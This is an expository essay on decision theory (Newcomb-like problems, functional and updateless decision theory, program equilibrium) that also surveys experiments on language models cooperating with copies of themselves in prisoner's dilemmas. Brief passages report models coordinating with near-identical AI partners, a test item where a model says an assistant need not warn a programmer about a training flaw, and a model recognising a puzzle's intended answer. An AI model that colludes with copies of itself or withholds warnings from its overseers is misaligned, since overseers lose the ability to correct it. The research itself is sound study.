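A functional agent also pays, because of the second difference between the formulas. On seeing tails, she intervenes on F(tails), which affects both what she hands over now and what the predictor would have forecast if the coin had landed heads. She uses her observation to identify which output to choose, but not to rule out the heads branch.

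Dai uses a second example to show that this doesn't mean ignoring evidence. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw an agent states the probability that the next ball will be red. The closer her probabilities are to the truth, the better she scores. She never updates. She considers every order in which the balls could be drawn and chooses, for each possible history, the answer that gives the best average score. Her answer to "one red ball so far" affects her score only in the orders that begin with a red ball, and in 4/9 of those the next ball is also red. So she answers 4/9, just as someone who updated would.

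The urn problem and counterfactual mugging differ because of the predictor. In the urn problem, the agent's answer matters only in situations where she gives it. In counterfactual mugging, her answer to "tails" also matters when the coin lands heads, because the predictor acts on what she would have answered if it had landed tails. An updateless agent departs from ordinary updating only when her response to an observation has consequences in situations where she doesn't make that observation.

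Dai's general rule was meant for an AI. Imagine that you are the AI's decision algorithm, and that all of its memories and sensory data reach you as a single input. You must return an output. The universe counts as a large program that runs you as one of its parts, and it may run you in several places. It may also contain other programs that always give the same output as you do. Since you aren't sure which program the universe is, you consider a list of candidates. For each output Y, you work out

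EU(Y) = sum over E of P_Y(E) × U(E),

where E is a complete history of how all the programs on the list run, and P_Y(E) is how likely that history is if your output is Y.

Dai soon revised this rule, because choosing the output for one input at a time can fail. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in rooms marked 1 and 2 and win a prize only if one says "left" and the other says "right". In room 1, "left" is a good output only if the output for room 2 is "right", but choosing the output for room 1 doesn't determine the output for room 2. In 2010 Dai proposed choosing a whole policy instead, such as "left in room 1, right in room 2". Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to choose among policies, though for simplicity their published formula is for choosing among acts.

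Someone designing an AI before the coin toss has a straightforward reason to make it pay, since a program that pays is worth $4,950 more than one that doesn't. It is much less obvious that a person who has seen the coin should give up $100 for a prize she knows she can't have.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

The central technical objection to all these theories is that they require the agent to suppose something impossible. When a functional agent evaluates taking both boxes, she supposes that her function outputs "both boxes" on an input for which it actually outputs "one box". A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact that could no more have been different than 6288 + 1048 could have been 3159. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and the agent has to make one for every option except the one she ends up choosing.

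Causal decision theorists can use Pearl's methods to infer from observation and experiment which arrows belong in a graph. Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for arrows that leave a mathematical function, and they call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Dai's updateless rule has the same gap, because the probabilities P_Y(E) come from a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that the agent is assumed to have. Soares and Levinstein concede that nobody has a full theory of counterpossibles, or of what makes two functions similar enough to vary together, but they think it is clear what the graph should look like in the cases they discuss.

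In some decision problems, it isn't clear what depends on your function's output. The philosopher Andy Egan imagines a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but you are fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and you don't want to die. Soares and Levinstein assume that being a psychopath depends on your function's output, because psychopaths just are people who would make certain choices. On this graph, you don't press the button. But they say you could also treat psychopathy as a condition that partly controls what people do, much like a lesion. The graph then has no arrow from the output to psychopathy, and the usual reason for not pressing is no longer part of the calculation. The formula doesn't determine which graph is correct.

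Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published three worries about these suppositions:

1. Mathematicians do reason from impossible suppositions, but only to refute them. If you suppose that there is a largest prime, you can derive a contradiction, and from a contradiction you can derive anything. If suppositions about F work like this, then if F recommended two boxes, the closed box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars, and it would contain a round square as well.
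2. The agent presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while she supposes that F has a different output. But basic arithmetic entails that F doesn't have that output. She is then certain of some statements while rejecting what follows from them, which breaks the rules of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility from simpler assumptions about preference and belief, also covers their theory. The theorem requires probabilities that obey the rules.
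3. We understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently. "F gives this output for this input" isn't about any particular time or place. If F had a different output in one problem, would it still have its usual output in another? If not, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

Schwarz shows how far such a supposition can reach with the example of a man deciding whether to have children. He is certain that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he might never have been born. So he has children and is miserable, although he already exists and an agent following causal decision theory in his position would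 live happily without them.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture, such as the twin prime conjecture, were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. They add that an agent only has to answer questions such as how a prediction of her choice would differ if her decision function had a different output, which doesn't require a general theory of impossible suppositions. People already answer such questions fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

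They also argue that causal decision theorists are in no better position, because a deterministic agent can take only one act, so a causal agent who compares several acts is also imagining things that can't happen. Schwarz disagrees. He says that when we consider what would happen if you took one box, we imagine your decision function outputting "one box" too, not outputting "both boxes" while your hand reaches for one. Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions of causal decision theory don't rely on a mathematical impossibility. Schwarz seems to be right, since a world in which a reliable predictor has made a mistake is strange but not mathematically impossible.

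Yudkowsky offers a better answer to the first worry. While an agent is still deliberating, she doesn't know which of her suppositions are impossible. She is like someone who hasn't yet multiplied 678 by 987 and can sensibly consider what each screen would show if the answer were 669,168. Even if she can guess her decision, she can still sensibly consider the alternatives as long as further thought might change her mind. This also weakens the second worry somewhat, because anyone who is sure of the basic rules of arithmetic but unsure of a long multiplication is already breaking the strict rules of probability. That fault, if it is one, is common to everyone, but it still counts against the claim about Joyce's theorem.

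However, this answer relies on the agent's uncertainty, which is usually handled with conditional probability. She would ask how likely the box is to be full *given that* her function outputs "both boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares note that this rule would be an evidential version of their theory, and it would bring back the evidentialist's difficulties. If a lesion affects which decision functions people have, then an agent who learns that hers outputs "smoke" has evidence that she has the lesion. To take one box and also smoke in such a case, she must be able to suppose that her function has a certain output in a way that differs from learning that it does.

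Yudkowsky suggests testing the rival suppositions by experiment. A causal agent who expects the closed box to be empty chooses only that box once, out of curiosity. She finds a million dollars in it, as a timeless agent would have predicted. A causal theorist can ask for a different test, in which an outside force unknown to the predictor presses the one-box button for the agent. The agent then finds the box empty, as she would have predicted. Yudkowsky admits that no experiment can settle the matter, because the theories differ only about the consequences of decisions that the agent doesn't make.

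### Doing without impossible suppositions

Schwarz wonders why the theory needs to suppose anything impossible. An agent could instead suppose that she is *the kind of agent* who takes one box, which is possible because such agents could exist. Sjölander also supposes only what is possible, since giving a new value to the variable for people's decision theory doesn't contradict any theorem. This helps with deciding which theory to teach, but someone who already has a decision function still needs to know what to suppose about its output.

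Schwarz's suggestion works well for a predictor who has examined you. If you had been a different kind of agent, her examination would have shown it, and she would have filled the box differently. It is less clear that the suggestion works for a twin. If the Mongolian calculator had been wired differently, the one on Neptune would still have shown 669,186. Similarly, if you had been a different kind of agent, your twin might still have been the kind she is. One can sometimes suppose an earlier change in whatever made you alike, such as a program from which you were both copied. But two agents who arrived at the same way of reasoning independently, like the humans and aliens with their calculators, have no such common source. Only the function itself links their choices, so the case for cooperating depends on making sense of what would happen if that function had a different output.

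## How alike two agents must be for their choices to be linked

The twins in the examples so far reason exactly alike. Few real agents do, so the argument for cooperating with someone you can't influence usually depends on partial similarity. How similar the two must be depends on the payoffs and on what the other player does when she doesn't reason as you do.

Under Hofstadter's payoffs, each player gets $3 for mutual cooperation and $1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets $5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the other player matches your choice with probability *q*, whichever choice you make, the expected value of cooperating is 3*q* dollars, and that of defecting is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 5, or 5 − 4*q* dollars. An evidentialist therefore cooperates when *q* is above 5/7.

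This calculation assumes that a partner who doesn't match you does the opposite, so she might cooperate *because* you defect. A more natural assumption is that she reaches your conclusion with probability *q* and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. If she would otherwise defect, your defection earns exactly $1, since she defects whether or not she reaches your conclusion, and the threshold falls to 1/3.

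| If she doesn't reach your conclusion, she | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth | Cooperate if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| does the opposite of what you do | 3*q* | 5 − 4*q* | 5/7 |
| defects | 3*q* | 1 | 1/3 |
| cooperates | 3 | 5 − 4*q* | 1/2 |

One condition covers all of these cases. Let *a* be the probability that she cooperates if you do, and *b* the probability that she cooperates if you defect. Cooperating is better when

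3*a* > 1 + 4*b*.

Your choice therefore has to change what you should expect from her, and a high rate of agreement does not ensure that. Two kind people who each cooperate 95% of the time, for unrelated reasons, will make the same choice about 90% of the time. But *a* and *b* are then both 0.95, so cooperating is worth $2.85 and defecting $4.80.

The theories differ in how they calculate *a* and *b*. A causal decision theorist treats them as equal, and 3*a* is never greater than 1 + 4*a*. An evidentialist uses ordinary conditional probabilities. A functional decision theorist counts only the correlations that arise because other systems compute her decision function, so she has to know which systems do.

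### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) argues that there is often no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If people in the foreign country write positive numbers with a minus sign, the two run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks no deeper fact settles which interpretation is right. The same would be true of you and a predictor's simulation of you, so whether functional decision theory recommends taking one box or two would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

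Philosophers have tried to define when a physical process carries out a given computation, but most of their accounts allow one process to carry out a great many at once. MacAskill points out that some part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as your decision function. If it did, you would have to suppose a different economy whenever you supposed that your function had a different output.

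Abram Demski, who researches theories of this family, agrees in the comments that this is a big challenge and that a satisfactory account must exclude the economy. But he thinks we have other reasons to need facts about which computations are running. If minds are computations, for example, such facts determine whether an organism is suffering. He adds that a decision problem's probabilities are also partly subjective, though he concedes that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

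The foreign calculator seems less troubling than the economy. Both calculators would display something different if the sum were different, and we can know this without deciding what the foreign one's minus sign means. In a twin dilemma, the payoffs also settle which of your twin's acts counts as cooperating. The economy is harder because someone free enough in their interpretation can find almost any computation in almost any process, and functional decision theory has no rule for excluding far-fetched interpretations.

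MacAskill's second objection is that tiny changes can reverse the theory's advice. Suppose a lesion makes people inclined to take one box and also puts the million in the closed box, through a physical process that involves no agent. A functional agent regards this as only a correlation and takes both boxes. Now suppose instead that another agent looks for the lesion and fills the box if she finds it. If she counts as a predictor, the functional agent should take one box. We can imagine a long series of cases between these two, in which the process gradually becomes more like an agent making a prediction. The advice must change somewhere in the series, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small physical change could matter so much.

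Demski answers that every theory has points where a slight change reverses its advice. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, you should choose the second, but a small change in their values would make the first better. This is a good answer as long as the values change gradually. They do if you are unsure whether the predictor has an accurate model of your function, since the value of taking one box then rises steadily with the probability that she has one. Near the point where the advice changes, the two choices are worth almost the same, so choosing wrongly loses you very little. In MacAskill's series, however, you may know exactly how the process works. If the process either models your function or doesn't, the value of taking one box jumps by $1,000,000 at a single step. To avoid the jump, functional decision theory needs a measure of how much one system depends on another's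 function, and nobody has supplied one.

He also objects that most real predictors don't model your reasoning. One might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Another might paint the clear box green because she knows green is your favourite colour and you will find that box hard to leave. An agent following functional decision theory takes both boxes in such cases, yet the intuition for taking one box doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works.

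Demski is willing to accept this result. Neal, who approaches the problem from causal decision theory, also distinguishes statistics from simulation, so not everyone shares the intuition that the prediction method doesn't matter. Demski also suggests that group statistics may not be entirely independent of your reasoning. Suppose you are Scottish and take both boxes because of a fairy tale you read as a child, which 10% of Scots also read. If your reasoning had led you to take one box, theirs might have too, and the statistics would be slightly different, though perhaps not enough to alter the forecast.

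An evidentialist avoids all three objections because she doesn't care why her partner's choice matches hers. But she still has to estimate how likely a match is. She could start by looking at how people and machines choose when they know something about the other player.

### An experiment on people

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published an experiment in 1992 in which students played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas on a computer, each time against a different opponent. Sometimes they learned the opponent's move before choosing their own. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

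A causal decision theorist who cares only about the payoffs defects in all three conditions. The students' pattern is closer to evidential reasoning. An agent's choice can be evidence about her opponent's only while she doesn't know what the opponent did, so an evidentialist who learns her opponent's move defects whatever it was.

Shafir and Tversky thought instead that people who don't know the opponent's move often fail to work through the two possibilities separately, and may act *as if* they could influence her while knowing that they can't. We can't tell from the rates which explanation is right, or whether the students considered their opponents similar enough to themselves to justify cooperating. An experimenter could test the second question only by varying how similar the opponents were to the students.

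### Language models that receive a similarity score

Two AI systems can be alike more easily than two people can. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that most people never face a copy of themselves, but software is easy to copy, and different people may use copies of one program to act for them.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas when they know nothing about their similarity to the other player, whether or not they reason at length first. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) then added a similarity score. In its dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each model was given a score between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten, defined as how similarly the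 two agents reason about the same problem. It was also told that both agents could see the score and that each was trying to maximize its own points. An earlier prompt had described the model only as a certain percentage "similar" to its opponent, which models interpreted in at least three incompatible ways.

Kundu and colleagues collected ten answers from each of nine models at each score.

| Model | What it did as the score rose |
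|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0% and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected, even at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at 80%, when it did so 70% of the time, and not at all above that |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

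The switch between 60% and 80% roughly matches the threshold calculation. With these payoffs, cooperating is better above 50% if a partner who doesn't follow your reasoning chooses independently of you, whatever her strategy, and above 75% if she does the opposite of what you do. Because the scores rose in steps of ten, a model should switch at 60% under the first assumption and at 80% under the second.

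Both assumptions appear in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. At a score of 60%, Gemma assumed in one answer that the other agent had a 40% chance of following an independent rational strategy, which meant defecting. At 80%, Claude Haiku calculated in one answer that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4, which is correct only if a partner who doesn't match does the opposite. Kundu and colleagues found the first assumption much more often.

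Models that defected also gave familiar reasons. GPT-5.4 mini argued that defection dominates. At 100% similarity, Claude Haiku argued that two identical players would both see this and defect, which is the symmetry objection to Hofstadter.

Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons in these texts. Concern for one's own payoff was important throughout, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the texts. So the models that cooperated seem to have done so mainly to earn more themselves, not out of concern for the other player.

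Changing the payoffs had roughly the expected effect. If each player gets 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates, mutual cooperation is worth 5 points instead of 2, and the threshold falls from 50% to 20%. In games with larger benefits like these, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%.

Other changes to the prompt affected cooperation in ways the calculation doesn't explain. When the prompt described the same scores as percentages of *difference*, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku never cooperated. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

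Several models responded to the score even when Kundu and colleagues told them it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which carry no information about how an agent will play. Gemini and Claude Haiku still cooperated more when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognized the scores as noise, but at a score of 100%, one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds. People can make a similar mistake. Burger and colleagues (2004), cited by Kundu and colleagues, found that people are more helpful to a stranger who shares their birthday.

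A real score would have to come from how the agents behave. In a further experiment, Kundu and colleagues compared the models' answers on existing tests and used the agreement rate as the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models' answers differed so much that they then defected almost every time. With questions about moral choices or personality, the scores were high, and the models gained about 72% of what they could have gained by always cooperating instead of always defecting. But two agents can agree about moral questions for unrelated reasons, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that one's move in a dilemma is good evidence of the other's.

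When the models judged likeness for themselves after reading another model's answers and reasoning, they also usually rated that model as highly similar to them, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where their answers often disagreed. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which one it judged.

### Likeness that the models work out for themselves

Language models might favour a partner because they recognize it as a copy of themselves, rather than because they expect it to make the same choice. Cuhel, Za and Panos (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated these explanations in a study of seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions. When a partner's choices matched theirs, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves, so shared identity seems to matter only as a sign that the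 choices will match.

Some agents can detect that they are similar to another agent without being given a similarity score. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, report that language-model agents which plan ahead settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. They propose that such an agent doesn't know its own decision-making algorithm, so it has to predict its own actions along with everything else. It infers from earlier rounds that its partner behaves much as it does, so when it considers cooperating, it has evidence that its partner will too.

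*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the underlying theory. Its agents are ideal Bayesian learners who count themselves as part of the world they are uncertain about. Evidential decision theory has trouble with agents who are certain of their own choices, but these agents avoid that problem because they are still learning how they decide. Because they are learning, their cooperation also depends on a history of play, so the theory doesn't directly apply to a partner with whom you have never interacted.

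Similarity can also help agents cooperate in ways that don't depend on their choices being linked. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 models and found that similar models cooperate more. In one of their games, a player chooses a secret word and gives a one-word hint, and the other player has to guess the word. A hint works better if both players make the same word associations. Neither has to treat her own choice as evidence of anything, so a causal decision theorist would benefit from the similarity as much as anyone else.

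### An equilibrium for partly similar players

Kundu and colleagues also turned the models' most common way of reasoning into a solution concept for symmetric games. Suppose everyone plays the same strategy, *s*, and you consider switching to another one, *t*. You assume that each of the others will also switch to *t* with probability *b* and will otherwise stay with *s*. Everyone playing *s* is a "similarity equilibrium" if, under this assumption, no switch would raise your expected payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, you would assume that the others all stay with *s*.

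In their dilemma, this works out as follows:

- If everyone cooperates, you get 2. If you switch to defecting, you get 1 if your partner follows and 3 if she doesn't, or 3 − 2*b* on average. Switching doesn't pay if *b* is at least 1/2.
- If everyone defects, you get 1. If you switch to cooperating, you get 2 if your partner follows and 0 if she doesn't, or 2*b* on average. Switching doesn't pay if *b* is at most 1/2.

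Cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium above 1/2. When *b* is 0, a similarity equilibrium is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, and when *b* is 1, it is the outcome Hofstadter recommends. The concept also applies to values in between, but some games have no similarity equilibrium there. In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, each player gets 1 for a tie, 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. If both play rock, switching to paper gets you 1 if your partner also switches and 2 if she doesn't, so you switch, and you then have the same reason to switch to scissors. Choosing at random isn't an equilibrium either, because partly similar players do better by settling on one move and often matching.

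Larger groups need more likeness to be sure of a good outcome. Kundu and colleagues prove that in a group of *n* players, your equilibrium payoff falls short of the best symmetric outcome by at most

*R* × (1 − *b*^(*n* − 1)),

where *R* is the difference between your highest and lowest possible payoffs. If *b* is 0.9, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall is 10% of that range with two players but about 86% with twenty.

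This is a worst case, and some groups do much better. In the three-player game that Kundu and colleagues used, each player has one point and can put it into a common pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. If you contribute, you lose half a point overall and each of the others gains half a point. If the others follow you with probability *b*, you can expect *b* points back, so you gain on average by contributing when *b* is above 1/2, as in the two-player game. Most of the models didn't play this way. Gemini contributed at high rates once the score reached 60%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku stopped contributing altogether. The equilibrium therefore describes the models' reasoning well for two players but not for three.

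As Kundu and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who uses this concept to guide choices must already accept some evidential reasoning. A causal decision theorist who considers switching sets *b* to zero, however alike the players are.

### What the models' choices can show

Decision theorists have also questioned language models directly. The DTBench test, mostly written by Caspar Oesterheld, has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of these have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in some case. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no agreed answer. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory. Kundu and colleagues quote a similar finding from Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of its model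 Claude Opus 4.7.

Most human specialists favour two boxes, so if we count increasingly capable models as expert judges, the two groups of experts disagree. The models' answers are also hard to interpret. Evidential and functional decision theory agree about Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma, so a model's "evidential" answers may reflect functional decision theory instead. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked which theory was correct.

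Some of the attitude questions don't measure agreement with a theory. A commenter on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives the example of a question about an AI assistant who notices that a programmer's training method will produce an agent that behaves as causal decision theory prescribes. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer, and Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. The test counts this as a causal answer, but someone could give it without accepting causal decision theory.

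Training can also change a model's opinion without giving it any new argument. The experiment on Kimi K2.6 placed the model in twin dilemmas in which it could give up one point so that its copy gained two. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt, scored each by how it would do, on average, against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If *k* of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator scores (2*k* − 17)/15 and each defector scores 2*k*/15, so defectors always score about 1.13 points more. Because the method compares answers only within a group, it rewards defection, even though each answer would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all defected.

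After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked in the abstract. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 of its answers changed from evidential to causal, and 2 changed the other way. The researchers warn that their set-up was far simpler than the training of commercial models. Still, the result shows that a model's stated theory may reflect which answers its training rewarded.

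Models may also recognize which answer a puzzle seems intended to produce. Before this training, Kimi wrote in one answer that many such puzzles "are designed to elicit this cooperation when the opponent is a copy", and then cooperated.

So none of these experiments can settle whether it is rational to cooperate with a twin. A causal theorist can say that the cooperating models make a common mistake, and an evidentialist can say the same of GPT-5.4 mini. But the experiments can supply the probabilities an evidentialist needs. If you know that a model cooperates when it expects its partner to reason as it does, you can better estimate how one copy's choice bears on another's.

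### Agents that read each other's code

A causal decision theorist has a reason to cooperate if the agents' similarity itself has effects, as it can when agents can inspect each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a computer program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. With Conitzer and Oesterheld's payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

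The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Alice and Bob both submit this program, they get 3 each. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects, leaving her with at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs alone, so this pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, known as a program equilibrium. Alice's choice of program *causes* Bob's program to cooperate or defect, so she doesn't have to treat her choice as evidence about Bob or suppose that they think alike.

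This equilibrium is fragile, because two programs that would behave identically will defect against each other if their code differs at all. Some researchers have therefore designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Oesterheld's simpler "εGroundedFairBot" cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

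The 1% prevents an endless regress. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on, but every step has a 1% chance of ending the chain with "cooperate". The chain is certain to end eventually, and each program then copies the answer of the one it simulated, so both cooperate.

To see why Alice wouldn't do better with another program, suppose hers cooperates with Bob's with probability *p*. Bob's then cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99*p*. With these payoffs, Alice gets 3 points if Bob's program cooperates and 1 point if hers defects, so she can expect

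3 × (0.01 + 0.99*p*) + (1 − *p*) = 1.03 + 1.97*p*.

This is highest when *p* is 1. She can achieve that with any program that always cooperates with Bob's, even if the two programs share no code.

Agents rarely let others read all of their code, but *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that a single number can be enough for them to cooperate. Each player submits a policy whose only input is a measure of how much the two policies differ. Suppose cooperating gives the other player 3 points and defecting gives the defector 1. Each player chooses a threshold, and her policy cooperates if the measured difference is no greater than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

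If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Suppose you lower yours by a small amount, *d*. Your policy then defects with probability 2*d*, because your threshold is lower and the measured difference is greater. The greater difference also makes the other player's policy defect with probability *d*. You gain 2*d* points from your own defections and lose 3*d* from the other player's, so you are worse off by *d*. A causal decision theorist can use this calculation because your new threshold changes the number that the other policy receives.

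Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that with a suitable measure of difference, players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than she could guarantee herself. Learning to cooperate is harder. When the researchers trained two initially random policies to do as well as possible against each other, the policies generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation only after first being trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies.

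Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that program equilibrium explains what Alice and Bob should submit, but not how an agent should reason once it is playing. It also depends on inspection, because Alice's program affects Bob's only if his can read it, or get a reliable report of it, before choosing. If neither can learn anything about the other's actual code, a causal agent again has no reason to cooperate, however similar the two programs are.

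## Keeping to a policy after the prediction has been made

Alice's submitted program can't change after Bob's program has read it, but a person can change her mind after a prediction has been made. Someone who fully intended to take one box may prefer to take both once the predictor has gone. The right choice depends on whether we judge her act by what it yields from then on or by the policy it belongs to.

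### Why two-boxers aren't rich

The simplest argument for judging policies is that one-boxers end up with more money. If a hundred one-boxers and a hundred two-boxers each play Newcomb's game against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the one-boxers can expect to win about $99 million in total and the two-boxers about $1.1 million. One-boxers cite this gap as a reason to doubt that two-boxing is rational.

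Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. Joyce supports this with a version of the problem quoted in Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018). On Monday a rich psychologist who knows you well offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He tells you that last Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. Refusing it now doesn't change your bank balance. People who refuse are richer on average, but a causal decision theorist can say that the psychologist has chosen to reward irrational people.

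Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a game can reward a bad theory. In their example, a predictor pays people for following the rule of picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but nobody should adopt the rule for that reason. This predictor rewards a particular way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor considers only which choice people will make. Someone who predictably takes one box out of superstition also gets the million. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the game punishes two-boxers, not rational agents, and that calling one-boxing irrational assumes the point in dispute.

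Greene agrees that the predictor isn't looking for irrationality, and thinks causal theorists should drop the complaint. They can accept that rational people sometimes end up poorer because someone has decided to pay for a predicted irrational act, which seems a more consistent position for them. This also limits what the argument from wealth can show, because both sides agree about who gets rich but disagree about whether that matters once the money is in place.

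### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which many people intuitively think you should keep to the policy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, you are dying in the desert when a driver offers to take you to the city if you promise to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether you are lying when you promise. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. You promise, she drives you to the city, and you are now standing at the cash machine.

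The deal depends on cooperation across time. The driver helps the person in the desert after predicting that the person in the city will pay. Once in the city, that person has to pay for a benefit she already has, although she can't influence the driver's earlier decision, just as she couldn't influence a twin's.

A causal agent therefore refuses to pay. So does an evidential agent, although she takes one box in Newcomb's problem when she can't see what is in the closed box. In the city she already knows that the driver rescued her, so paying gives her no further evidence of the rescue, only evidence that she will have less money. Both agents can foresee in the desert that they will refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there.

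Suppose that an agent's disposition settles what the driver is likely to detect. Someone disposed to pay can expect to lose

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990,

and someone disposed to refuse can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. The driver doesn't need to be nearly so perceptive. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, gives her an accuracy of 70%, which makes the expected losses $300,700 for paying and $700,000 for refusing. Paying remains the better disposition as long as her accuracy is above about 50.03%.

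### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see both boxes full. You see that both are full. Gibbard and Harper discussed a similar variant in 1981, in which you open the closed box before deciding whether to take the $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the hitchhiker's problem again. Being rescued corresponds to finding a full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000. If you add $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes, you get exactly the payoffs for the boxes:

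| What was predicted, and what you do | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You give up the $1,000, as predicted | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You keep it, contrary to the prediction | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| The prediction was that you would keep it | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Causal and evidential agents both take both boxes, for the reasons they gave for not paying. A functional agent considers what would happen under each output her decision function could have for the input "both boxes are full". If the output is "one box", there is a 99% chance that the predictor fills the second box. There is also a 1% chance that she wrongly leaves it empty, in which case the agent takes the $1,000. This output is worth

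0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

If the output is "both boxes", the second box is full only when the predictor makes a mistake, so this output is worth

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

She takes one box even though she can see the million. As in counterfactual mugging, her calculation still includes the possibilities that she can see didn't happen.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, most people think you should take both transparent boxes, though many would pay the driver in the hitchhiker case. They suspect that people answer differently because of how the two stories are told. In the first you picture the cash you are leaving behind, and in the second you picture dying in the desert and then cheating the person who saved you. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But the equivalence of the two problems can also be used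 to argue against paying. If gratitude and the duty to keep promises explain why we would pay, and the dollar figures are supposed to include everything you value, then we should set those feelings aside in the hitchhiker case too.

Not everyone finds it natural to take both boxes when they are transparent. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that many of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class came to agree that their reasoning also favoured taking only one box in this case. These students, who weren't evidentialists, thought committing yourself to one box would make it likely that the predictor put the million there.

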